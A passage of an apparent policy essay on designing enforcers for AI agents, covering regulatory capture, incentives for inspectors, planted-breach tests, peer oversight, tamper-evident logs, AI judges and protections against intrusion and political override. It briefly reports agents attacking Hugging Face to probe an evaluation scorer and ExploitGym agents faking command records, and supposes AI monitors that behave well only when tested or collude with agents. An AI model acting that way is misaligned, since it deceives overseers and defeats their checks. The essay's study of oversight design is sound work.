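In an arbitration system where token holders decide cases, anyone with enough money can buy votes. A dispute in March 2025 shows how much influence a large holder can have. Users of the betting site Polymarket had staked about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The dispute went to UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. The holders ruled that a deal had been agreed, although the two countries had not signed one. Reports at the time attributed about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes cast, to a single holder using three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its own guidance but did not refund the losing side.

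Some traders denied that this was an attack. They argued that the large holders had no bets on the outcome and voted with the expected majority because UMA penalises voters in the minority. If so, the holders may not have been corrupt, but a few of them could still determine the result. An AI enforcer that used such a system for appeals would have to make sure buying a decisive share of the votes cost more than any ruling was worth.

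### Telling information from distortion

Companies sometimes ask for a rule change because the rule is bad. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that it takes more than a rule that matches one group's preferences to establish capture.

Counting suspicious activity doesn't establish that an enforcer has been captured. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled the differences by discussion. The list also includes hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, which a company can do without influencing a regulator.

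The results also depended on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their work is more useful as a list of things to investigate.

Stronger evidence would come from connecting a company's influence to a particular decision, then checking that decision against information the company didn't supply. Suppose firms ask the weather service to loosen its detector, claiming that it suspends too many honest agents. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of suspensions. If they find as many mistakes as the firms claimed, the firms have given the enforcer useful information. If they find few mistakes and the enforcer loosens the detector anyway,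 it becomes more likely that the firms' influence distorted the decision.

An auditor could also check whether an enforcer treats similar firms alike. This is difficult with human officials because no two cases are identical. With an AI enforcer, the auditor can run the same case twice, changing only the firm's name. If the enforcer suspends an unknown firm in 80 out of 100 cases and a large donor in 60 of the same cases, it is favouring the donor.

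This test would miss a rule that helps large firms without naming them, such as the concentration limit of 0.80. To find that kind of favouritism, the auditor would need a record of who requested each change to the manifest, what evidence they offered and which firms gained.

Some efforts to influence a policy give people almost no information about it. According to the Los Angeles Times, Leading the Future's strategy was to run advertisements about issues such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if they didn't mention AI. A voter who saw an advertisement like that would learn nothing about why a single national rule might be better than separate state rules.

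### One regulator or several

A single state regulator gives companies one office to influence, and if they succeed, the rules can weaken for the whole industry. Ball considers a centralised regulator a poor choice, partly for reasons of political economy, and thinks it essential to have several licensed private bodies. Capturing one of them would directly affect only its clients. But if firms can choose their regulator, other firms may move to the captured one because it is lenient.

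Something similar happened with credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Bond issuers usually pay for the ratings, so before the 2008 financial crisis a bank selling mortgage securities could take its business to the agency that offered the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

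Competition may have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of a third large agency, Fitch, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). As Fitch's market share rose, the two established agencies gave more favourable ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

Firms can benefit from shopping around for a regulator even if every regulator is honest. Suppose each of five regulators independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe AI agent. If a firm must accept the first decision, its chance of approval is 10 per cent. If it can approach all five privately and use any approval it receives, its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

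Defenders of competing regulators can reply that a lenient regulator would risk losing its licence under both Hadfield and Clark's proposal and Ball's. A government could also require firms to disclose every regulator they approached. Companies can put pressure on a single national regulator too, by withholding their services from the country, as Birhane and colleagues note some have done.

These protections work best against frequent harms. A government can quickly see whether a regulator's clients are overloading a weather service. Rare disasters are harder to guard against, because a careless regulator may have an excellent record until the first one happens. Mortgage ratings also looked better while house prices were rising. For such risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results. That requires technical expertise, and the government's shortage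 of it is one of the main reasons for licensing private regulators.

### Capture as an argument against enforcement

The risk of capture can also be an argument against having a specialised enforcer at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written specifically for AI are likely to end up serving the largest technology companies, because they are better organised than the public. He would rely mainly on the general law of injury, contract and crime, which courts already apply to everyone.

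A law about AI needs definitions, thresholds and exemptions, and companies can lobby over each one. They have fewer opportunities to influence a court that applies a general rule to one dispute at a time.

General law is less useful when no single party has clearly caused the harm. If fifty agents together overload the weather service, a farmer who missed a storm warning would struggle to win a case against any one operator. Someone would still need to set a cap on the agents' use of the service and enforce it.

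Companies may also warn of capture because they want less regulation. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these warnings are sincere and cite research by Adler (2021) on Boston, where accusations of capture helped to legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. Most of their interviewees feared that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none, so abandoning enforcement to avoid capture would produce the outcome they feared.

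A company's warning about capture can be true whatever its motives, and Dickinson has other objections to AI-specific law, including the difficulty of predicting technology. But there are ways to make capture harder without giving up enforcement. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and more transparency about lobbying. A company that warns of capture but opposes these measures is probably more worried about enforcement than about capture.

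## Who oversees the enforcer

Outside auditors can make an enforcer harder to capture, but auditors can be lazy or corrupt too. If a weather service hires an inspector to watch AI agents, somebody has to watch the inspector, and somebody else has to watch that person. Nobody can pay for an endless chain of overseers, so designers have to decide where the chain ends and why anyone should trust the last person in it.

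The deterrence condition leaves out this problem because it treats the chance of detection as fixed. An inspector who skips inspections or takes bribes lowers that chance. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) makes a similar point about Nash equilibria, which are defined only over the moves that the rules allow, even though players can also break the rules. He calls the game that includes illegal moves the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when both the agents and the inspector find illegal moves less attractive than legal ones.

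### Where the chain can end

Hurwicz doesn't accept that the regress makes enforcement impossible, and describes several ways in which it can stop.

Some enforcement needs no guard. Hurwicz gives the example of parking-lot devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit. The weather service could set its server to ignore an agent's requests beyond twenty per minute. There would then be no inspector to bribe, although somebody would still have to configure the server.

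The chain of overseers can also end with someone honest. Hurwicz calls people "intervenors" if their ethics rule out corruption and they have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks they may be rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

Self-interest can sometimes be enough to motivate oversight. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members. The officials didn't need to be unusually honest to do this, because it helped their careers and protected them from blame.

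In a democracy, voters can be the last overseers. If inspectors are corrupt and their supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the inspectors. Nobody has to watch the voters, because they are protecting themselves from harm. But voters can only punish failures they know about, and those harmed, such as farmers and sailors who depend on a weather service, may each lose too little to pay attention.

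Finally, guards might watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if watching makes the watched guard truthful, but that assumes most of what the circle is supposed to achieve. Suppose guard 1 steals and guard 2 says nothing. Guard 3 should report guard 2, but guard 1 can offer to overlook guard 3's silence. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers the circle vulnerable because each monitor has some indirect control over its own monitor.

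Officials who oversee one another in a circle can settle into either honesty or corruption. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives a simple model in which the chance of catching a corrupt official equals the share of officials who are honest. Suppose the job pays more than the official could earn elsewhere, by exactly the size of a typical bribe. The official can then expect to earn more by staying honest if fewer than half of officials are corrupt, and more by taking bribes if more than half are. A temporary crackdown that brings the corrupt share below half can have a permanent effect, because staying honest remains the better-paid choice after the crackdown ends.

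Mutual oversight is most likely to avoid an endless chain of overseers when most participants start out honest. It also helps if nobody oversees their own overseer, and if someone outside the group can replace its members when it fails.

### A chain without honest people

Adding levels of paid overseers doesn't solve the problem if everyone in the chain cares only about money. Strulovici models a chain in which the first monitor investigates a possible crime, the second investigates whether the first made an unfounded accusation, and so on. Investigating takes effort and sometimes misses real wrongdoing. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can accept a payment to keep quiet.

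Two requirements push the rewards upwards. A monitor collects a reward for making an accusation, so the fine for an unfounded one has to be large enough to deter monitors from inventing accusations. The next monitor's reward for exposing an unfounded accusation has to be at least as large as that fine, or the accuser could bribe the next monitor to stay silent.

Suppose the first monitor's reward is 500, and a monitor who invents an accusation has an 80 per cent chance of being fined. The fine must be at least 625, because 80 per cent of 625 is 500. The second monitor's reward must then also be at least 625, which requires a second fine of about 781, and so on. Ten levels up, the reward exceeds 4,600.

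Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor at any level investigates and reports truthfully, even if the monitors never collude. Monitors whose rewards are near the limit have no reason to be honest, so those below them have nothing to fear from being dishonest, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the first monitor. If the monitors do collude, they hide whatever they discover.

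The result depends on the assumptions that neighbouring monitors can make deals and that nobody has ethical motives. Strulovici takes it as evidence that institutions need some people who behave ethically. The result does not apply to a short chain that ends with an honest auditor or an angry electorate, so effort is better spent on choosing the last overseer than on adding another level below.

### Paying an inspector to refuse bribes

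Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed using pay to deter corruption. An inspector who earns more than he could elsewhere would lose that extra income if his employer caught him taking a bribe and fired him.

Olken sets out a version with a single period. The inspector earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If he takes a bribe b, his employer catches him with probability q, and he ends up with v. Otherwise he keeps both the wage and the bribe. Refusing the bribe pays when

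w − v ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

With a bribe of 500 and a one-in-five chance of being caught, the extra pay has to be at least 2,000, which is four times the bribe.

The employer can offer less extra pay if the job lasts, because a dismissed inspector loses it in every future period. Let R be the extra pay per period. Let d be the discount factor, which measures how much the inspector values money a period from now. If d is 0.9, then 100 next month is worth 90 today. All the future extra pay is worth dR + d²R + d³R and so on, which adds up to dR/(1 − d). If the inspector keeps the bribe even when caught, refusing it pays when

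q · d · R/(1 − d) ≥ b.

In the earlier example of false alarms, the sanction for a breach had to be 500, so a firm would pay the inspector up to 500 to drop the case. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.9, the future extra pay is worth 9R, and an inspector who takes the bribe expects to lose a fifth of it, or 1.8R. R therefore has to be about 278 per period.

An inspector who expects to leave soon is much harder to keep honest. If d is 0.5, the required extra pay rises from 278 to 2,500. This is a reason to be careful about staffing an enforcer with people on short secondments from the companies it regulates.

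The number of cases also matters. An inspector who deals with ten guilty firms in a month could collect 5,000 in bribes. If the chance of being caught that month were still one in five, the extra pay would have to be about 2,778. An enforcer of rules for AI agents might handle thousands of cases a month, so it needs checks on individual cases as well as occasional reviews of each inspector.

A weaker detector requires larger sanctions, which invite larger bribes, so keeping inspectors honest also costs more. If a cheaper detector caught 15 per cent of rule-breakers instead of 25, with the same rate of false alarms, the sanction would have to double to 1,000, and the inspector's extra pay would have to rise to about 556.

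Becker and Stigler suggested that inspectors could buy their jobs. The entry fee would cancel out the extra pay, so an inspector would earn only the market wage overall but still have a lot to lose from dismissal. Olken points out that high entry fees would encourage the state to dismiss inspectors without cause so that it could sell their jobs again. Someone would therefore also have to oversee the state.

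There is some evidence that pay and monitoring work together. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) of hospitals in Buenos Aires during a 1996 crackdown on corruption. The prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6 per cent while monitoring was most intense. When monitoring eased, prices rose to 9.7 per cent below their original level. Hospitals that paid their procurement officers more had significantly lower prices only in this later period. High pay may add little when officials already expect to be caught, and the formula implies that it does nothing when they have no chance of being caught.

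### Paying for reports

An enforcer could pay its inspectors a reward for each breach they report. If the reward is 500, a firm facing a sanction of 500 has no reason to offer a larger bribe. But an inspector can then earn 500 by accusing an innocent firm.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, analyse bribery, the framing of innocent people, and extortion by threatening to frame them. Framing and extortion weaken deterrence in the same way as false alarms.

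In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11 per cent. Without corruption, this deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offence. With corruption, an offender who is caught pays a bribe of $7,000 instead of the fine. Innocent people are 30 per cent as likely to face the same demand. Enforcement now deters only people who would gain less than

(1 − 0.3) × 0.11 × $7,000 = $539.

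Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward is a compromise, since a high one discourages bribery but encourages framing. They also find that bribery and framing should carry the maximum penalty, but that demanding money from innocent people should carry none. Under their assumptions, penalizing such demands may lead inspectors to frame people instead, which is worse. An enforcer that pays for reports therefore needs a way to tell whether they are true.

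### Testing the monitor with planted breaches

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working version; published 2012) proposes giving the monitor questions whose answers someone already knows. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. A fixed wage gives him no reason to check, and if she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking.

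Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and a correct till on the others. Bob doesn't know which nights she took money, so he has to count it to find out which answer will earn his wage.

The weather service could test its inspector in the same way. Suppose checking the logs takes the inspector effort worth 20 a day, and the service plants a breach on one day in ten. The service pays the inspector 30 for correctly reporting that there was no breach and 300 for correctly reporting a planted one.

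| What the inspector does | Average pay per day | After the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 57 | 37 |
| Always reports no breach | 27 | 27 |
| Always reports a breach | 30 | 30 |

Checking is the best choice, but planting breaches less often raises the scheme's cost per test. If breaches are planted one day in a hundred, the payment for finding one has to be at least 2,000. Rahman acknowledges that the payments in his model can become arbitrarily large as the tests become rarer.

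Many organisations already use similar tests. Rahman describes how the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport baggage inspectors' screens. Police departments have left wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people for small online tasks, includes images of known quality among those that workers assess.

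A planted breach used to test an enforcer for AI agents has to resemble a real one, or the enforcer will look only for planted ones. It also has to be harmless. The tester could run its own agent that exceeds the cap for a minute at a quiet time, but shouldn't overload the service during a storm.

The enforcer also has to deal with real breaches. Ann's scheme assumes that nobody else steals from the till, so if a waiter took money on a night when Ann didn't, Bob would lose his wage for reporting it. An enforcer should therefore investigate any report that doesn't match a planted breach and pay the inspector if the report is correct.

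The tester who keeps the list of planted breaches may have a reason to lie about it. A tester that pays the inspector out of its own budget can save money by denying that it planted a breach that the inspector found. It could avoid suspicion by giving an outside auditor a sealed copy of the list before each round of tests.

The less often an inspector misses breaches, the more tests it takes to expose a miss. If an inspector misses 10 per cent of breaches, 20 planted breaches have an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one miss. If it misses 1 per cent, about 300 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. Running that many tests would be expensive with a human inspector but cheap with a program. However, a capable AI monitor may be better at recognising the tests, and one that behaves well only when tested would pass all 300.

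### Dividing the work

When different bodies handle detection, judgment and sanctioning, none of them can punish an agent alone. In the simulated market, for example, the Oracle could open a case but not impose a fine.

Dividing enforcement among several bodies protects innocent firms better than it protects the public. Suppose each of three bodies independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. An innocent firm can be deliberately punished only if all three are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent. But if any one of them can drop a case, a guilty firm needs only one corrupt body to escape, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 27 per cent. With a single body, both probabilities would be 10 per cent.

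Appeals have a similar bias, because operators have good reason to contest a wrongful suspension but won't complain when their agents escape punishment. An outside auditor should therefore examine a random sample of the cases the enforcer dropped, as well as those that ended in a sanction. People harmed by a breach could also have a right to ask for a review when the enforcer closes a case.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes other safeguards from public procurement. Some large construction projects use "probity advisors", outsiders who sit in on meetings and bid evaluations solely to observe conduct. Agencies also rotate their staff so that no overseer becomes too familiar with the firms they regulate. An AI enforcer's human reviewers could rotate between groups of operators for the same reason.

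Olken's lecture includes evidence on outside audits from his experiment with village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages were told before construction that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, rather than with the usual 4 per cent chance. Engineers then took core samples from the roads and estimated what the materials and labour had cost. About 28 per cent of reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with about 19 per cent in villages with them.

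Most of the missing spending therefore remained even when an audit was certain to happen. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as incomplete receipts, rather than evidence that could support a criminal case. In the formula for the inspector's pay, q has to be the chance of being both caught and punished. An auditor who finds an unexplained gap in an enforcer's records also needs some power to act on it, such as suspending the official responsible.

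The audits also led villages to hire more relatives of local officials. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who worked on the project. An enforcer under audit could similarly shift its favours to decisions that auditors don't check. If they examine only suspensions, for example, the enforcer might let a favoured firm's warnings expire early.

### How many peers are enough

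If AI agents oversee each other, designers need to know how many overseers it takes to contain a few bad ones. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give an answer for decisions that agents make in sequence in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

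The main example has six factories and three lakes. The factories release a pollutant one after another, and each can choose between two lakes. Four of the factories can reach each lake, and the fish in it die only if all four use it. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can save the fish by itself if it sends its three loads to three different lakes. The other agent can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three. The arrangement has two-oversight because the fish die only if both agents fail, so one rogue agent cannot kill them by itself.

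In general, guarding against k rogue agents that work together requires (k + 1)-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control can achieve (k + 1)-oversight, then some division among just k + 1 agents can too. For example, three agents are enough to guard against two rogue ones whenever such protection is possible. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable division or shows that none exists.

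Some decisions don't allow two-oversight. In a smaller example with three factories, where two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, no division of control provides it.

The theorem also covers only the harm that the designer specifies. If three agents must all approve a suspension, two rogue agents can't cause a wrongful one, because the third can refuse. But a single rogue agent can keep a rule-breaker connected by refusing to approve. A majority vote among three agents prevents one rogue agent from causing either harm, and a majority vote among 2k + 1 agents does the same for k rogue agents. The honest agents then have to act together, since none of them can prevent a bad result alone.

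An honest agent with the power to stop a wrongful suspension may not realise that it is wrongful, or may not bother to check. Törnberg proposes a way to motivate peer reviewers in scientific publishing, in which operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit their own papers. He warns that this could encourage superficial reviews and suggests that reviewers also review each other's reviews, which adds another level of oversight.

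### What a log can prove

All these overseers depend on records. If the enforcer can rewrite its records, an auditor may see a perfectly consistent history that never happened.

A tamper-evident log makes it difficult to change records unnoticed. For each entry, a program calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one character of the entry changes. Each new entry also includes the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes Monday's record from 25 requests to 18, anyone who recalculates its hash can see that it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

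The enforcer could still change Monday's entry and recalculate every hash after it. To detect this, someone outside the enforcer needs a copy of the latest hash. If the weather service sends that hash to an auditor every hour, the service can't rewrite anything older than an hour without producing a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

With an outside copy, the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the record since the hash arrived, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. In the earlier example, a faulty counter recorded 25 requests when an agent had sent 18, and a tamper-evident log would preserve that error. The ExploitGym agents faked records of some of their commands, and storing those transcripts securely would not have made them accurate.

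The log may also be incomplete. If an inspector takes a bribe and never opens a case, there is no entry to alter. Numbering cases helps an auditor notice when someone removes one, but not when someone fails to create one.

An auditor needs a second record of the agent's requests that the enforcer doesn't control. The agent's operator and the company that carries the network traffic could each keep one, for example. If the enforcer recorded 25 requests and the other two recorded 18, the auditor would have good reason to suspect the enforcer's counter. Planting breaches also tests whether the enforcer's log is complete, since the auditor knows which cases should be in it.

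### When the enforcer is an AI system

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that courts answer questions about AI agents' conduct slowly and after the fact, through processes unconnected to the systems where the conduct took place. Volume is as much of a problem as speed. A person who spends five minutes on each case can review 96 in an eight-hour day. If a thousand agents each produce one suspicious event an hour, the enforcer would need 250 people to review the resulting 24,000 cases a day. Most enforcers will want a program to do at least some of this work.

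A fixed program, such as the Oracle, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data, so an auditor can rerun a case and check the result. Its mistakes are usually predictable, which makes them easier to correct but also easier for rule-breakers to exploit.

A machine-learned judge, such as a language model, can take into account circumstances that no written rule covers. For example, it might identify an approaching storm as the reason fifty agents requested data at once. But its verdict may depend on how a party words an explanation, and nobody can find every weakness by reading its code. Overseers have to test it with planted cases and samples of real ones, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, because earlier results apply only to the version tested.

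Extra pay can't keep either kind of program honest, since neither has a wage to lose. The incentive has to apply to the company that supplies or runs the program. In the formula for the inspector's pay, R becomes the company's monthly profit from the contract above what it could earn elsewhere. If the company also operates agents that face 5,000 a month in sanctions, it could gain that amount by making the judge lenient. With the same chance of being caught and the same discount factor, the contract would have to bring in about 2,778 a month in extra profit to keep the company honest. Choosing a supplier whose own agents don't come before the judge would be simpler.

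Using several AI judges is less helpful if they run on the same model. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict in 10 per cent of cases, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases if the judges' errors are independent, but in 10 per cent if all three always make the same errors. In the second case, the two extra judges add expense without improving accuracy.

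Real models probably fall in between. If every judge errs on the same 5 per cent of cases and the remaining errors are independent, a panel of three is wrong in about 5.8 per cent of cases. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 5 per cent. The (k + 1) result has the same weakness. Three overseers may be enough to contain two rogue agents, but if the overseers share a model, a fault that makes one of them go rogue may affect all three.

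Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators, using different models where possible, and recording each reviewer's assessment before it sees the others' so that an early mistake doesn't spread. Knowing which model each reviewer runs on also helps identify shared errors. Different models may still share much of their training data, so an enforcer should measure how often its reviewers make the same mistake on cases with known answers.

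None of these measures rules out collusion between an AI monitor and the agents it monitors, and Rahman acknowledges the same weakness in his scheme of planted breaches.

### Automatic refusal and human approval

An enforcer can divide decisions between software and people. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes one way to do this, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. A digital legal instrument would govern each registered system, and software would evaluate the AI system's acts against that instrument as they happened, using the law in force at the time. Some clauses would be deterministic, and others would require "semantic evaluation". The proposal also covers human approvals and includes a "legal kill switch" to revoke a system's authority.

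Software can safely refuse an act when the rule is exact and a mistaken refusal does little harm. For example, it can enforce a limit of twenty requests a minute, because an agent whose request is refused can send it again a few seconds later. People make these decisions in advance, when they write the rule. Human approval is more useful for rules that require judgment and for acts that nobody could undo, such as deleting a firm's archive of weather data.

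The workload limits how many decisions people can review. Suppose a thousand agents each propose ten significant acts a day. If people have to approve all 10,000, at five minutes each, the enforcer needs about 105 reviewers. If software decides 99 per cent of them, it needs only one or two. But a reviewer who receives 1,000 requests in a day has less than 30 seconds for each. The records would still show that a person had approved every act, although that person might have read almost nothing.

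Overseers can test whether human reviewers check requests carefully by planting some that should be rejected. If a reviewer approves most of them, the enforcer should reduce the reviewer's workload or stop describing the process as human oversight.

Designers also need to decide what happens when an agent escalates a decision and nobody answers. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats failure of the escalation channel as a separate problem. The agent should normally wait if the act is irreversible. But waiting can cause harm, for example when an agent needs permission to exceed its cap on requests to send a storm warning. A person could approve a narrow exception for storms in advance, with a limit on the number of extra requests and a review afterwards.

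An enforcer could reduce human oversight without announcing it by having more kinds of acts judged automatically. Changes to the rule that determines which acts are judged automatically should therefore go through the same procedure as changes to the sanctions, and auditors should track what share of decisions people still make.

The architecture also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the registry. The proposal calls for an independent registry but leaves open how the registry and its control systems would be governed, along with a formal threat model and empirical tests. An organisation that could revoke any agent's authority would itself be an enforcer, so it too would need outside audits and somebody with the power to dismiss the people who run it.

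## How the enforcer is protected from attack and political override

An enforcer that takes no bribes and makes few mistakes can still fail if someone breaks into its computers, cuts its budget or ignores its rulings. Someone has to be able to dismiss the people who run it, but that power can also stop honest people from doing the job well. Most protections against these threats make the enforcer harder to stop, which is dangerous if it goes wrong.

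### Intrusion

An intruder might want to switch off sanctions, suspend a competitor's agents or copy the trade secrets that firms have handed over. AI agents may try to break in too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about their evaluation's scorer, and an enforcer's detector would be a similar target.

The enforcer can hire independent specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Intruders could use that report until the weaknesses are fixed, so the enforcer has to trust the testers and restrict who reads it. Like tests of an AI judge, these tests go out of date whenever the software changes.

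Another protection is to keep the shutdown controls out of the agents' reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions a platform from the chip company NVIDIA that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine is imposed from separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own machine would still not control the machine that shuts it off.

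Designers also have to decide what happens if an attack takes the enforcer offline. Letting agents continue without limits gives rule-breakers a reason to attack the enforcer, while stopping all agents lets an attacker disrupt every business that relies on them. The weather service could avoid both outcomes by having its own server apply the cap of 20 requests a minute until the enforcer recovers.

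An enforcer can split approval among several key-holders so that an intruder cannot issue false suspensions with one stolen password. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 5 per cent chance of having a key stolen during the year and a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable in any given hour. If these events are independent, the number of approvals required has the following effects.

| Approvals needed | Chance that thieves hold enough keys | Chance that the enforcer can't act within the hour |
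|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.0001% | 67.2% |

Requiring several approvals slows the enforcer down. To reduce the delay, it could require one approval for a suspension of up to an hour and three for anything longer, so that a thief with one key could do only brief damage. The figures in the table are far too optimistic if all five people store their keys with the same company, or if one official can dismiss all five.

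### Withdrawal of access

An enforcer that relies on a firm's voluntary cooperation can lose access to evidence whenever the firm changes its mind. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the Hugging Face attack from inside the company. An enforcer with a legal right of access does not need the firm's consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has such a right and has used subpoenas to demand documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

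The right to obtain evidence works only if withholding evidence costs a firm more than handing it over. If a firm's logs would expose a breach that carries a sanction of 500, and the fine for withholding them is 100, the firm will withhold them. The fine has to be more than 500, but then an honest firm that loses its logs in a hardware fault would pay it too. Requiring firms to keep a second copy with an outside company would make claims of lost logs less common and easier to check.

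Firms can also delay enforcement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, has to keep its investigations confidential until a settlement or final decision. In National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says that accounting firms therefore try to "slow roll" cases, so that the public learns of them only years later. Confidentiality protects firms that turn out to be innocent. But an AI developer that delayed a case for three years might have replaced the model under investigation several times. Making cases public after a deadline would reduce the benefit of delay, but would do some harm to the reputations of innocent firms.

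Greater access also makes intrusion more damaging, because the enforcer holds more of other people's secrets.

### Budget cuts and the PCAOB

A legislature that funds an enforcer every year can weaken enforcement without changing any rule. In the earlier example, an enforcer that audited 250 of 1,000 agents a round needed a sanction of at least 400. If a budget cut reduces audits by a tenth, the sanction has to rise to about 444. If the law caps the sanction at 400, breaking the rule becomes profitable.

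A levy on the regulated industry avoids the annual budget vote, and it can grow with the enforcer's workload. If an audit costs $20, a levy of $5 per agent pays for auditing a quarter of the agents, whether there are 1,000 or 4,000. But a levy also weakens control over the enforcer's spending, and the enforcer may become reluctant to exclude agents, since every agent it excludes stops paying.

The PCAOB shows how much protection a levy gives in practice. Congress created it in 2002 to register accounting firms, set auditing standards, inspect audits and discipline auditors. Its money comes mainly from an annual fee on public companies, with a smaller share from brokers and dealers. Congress doesn't vote on the fee each year, and the PCAOB doesn't depend on a payment that an accounting firm could withhold after a bad inspection.

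But the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget and fee every year. In January 2026, the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the fee by 18.4 per cent to $306 million. It also reduced the chairperson's pay by 52 per cent and other board members' pay by 42 per cent. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the fee functions as a tax and called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on the PCAOB's authority over audit firms. He has a point, since the companies that pay the fee have no vote on how much the PCAOB spends. However, the fee didn't protect the PCAOB from cuts, because it gave the SEC the control over funding that Congress would otherwise have had.

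In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. Other changes have followed. In January 2026, the SEC filled four of the board's five seats at once (SEC, 2026). The new chairman had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms that the PCAOB inspects. In March, the SEC began recruiting for its own group to investigate auditors. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

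These changes don't prove that anyone wanted to protect bad auditors. A chairman from the industry may know where auditors skimp on their work, and some of the rules may have cost more than they were worth. The PCAOB also still has an enforcement division, which the board reorganised in November into five specialised units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit" (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). But the SEC changed the PCAOB's leadership and budget within a month, without any new law.

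An AI enforcer could have firmer protection if the law set the levy that funds it by a formula and only new legislation could lower it. The legislature would then find it harder to correct a formula that turned out too generous.

### Dismissal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Fixed terms are supposed to let officials make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. They also keep bad officials in place, so the law usually allows dismissal for misconduct. Staggered terms prevent one government from replacing everyone at once. PCAOB members serve staggered fixed terms, but these give them little security because the Supreme Court struck down their protection from dismissal in 2010.

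The FTC had stronger protection until 2026. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the reasons listed in the law.

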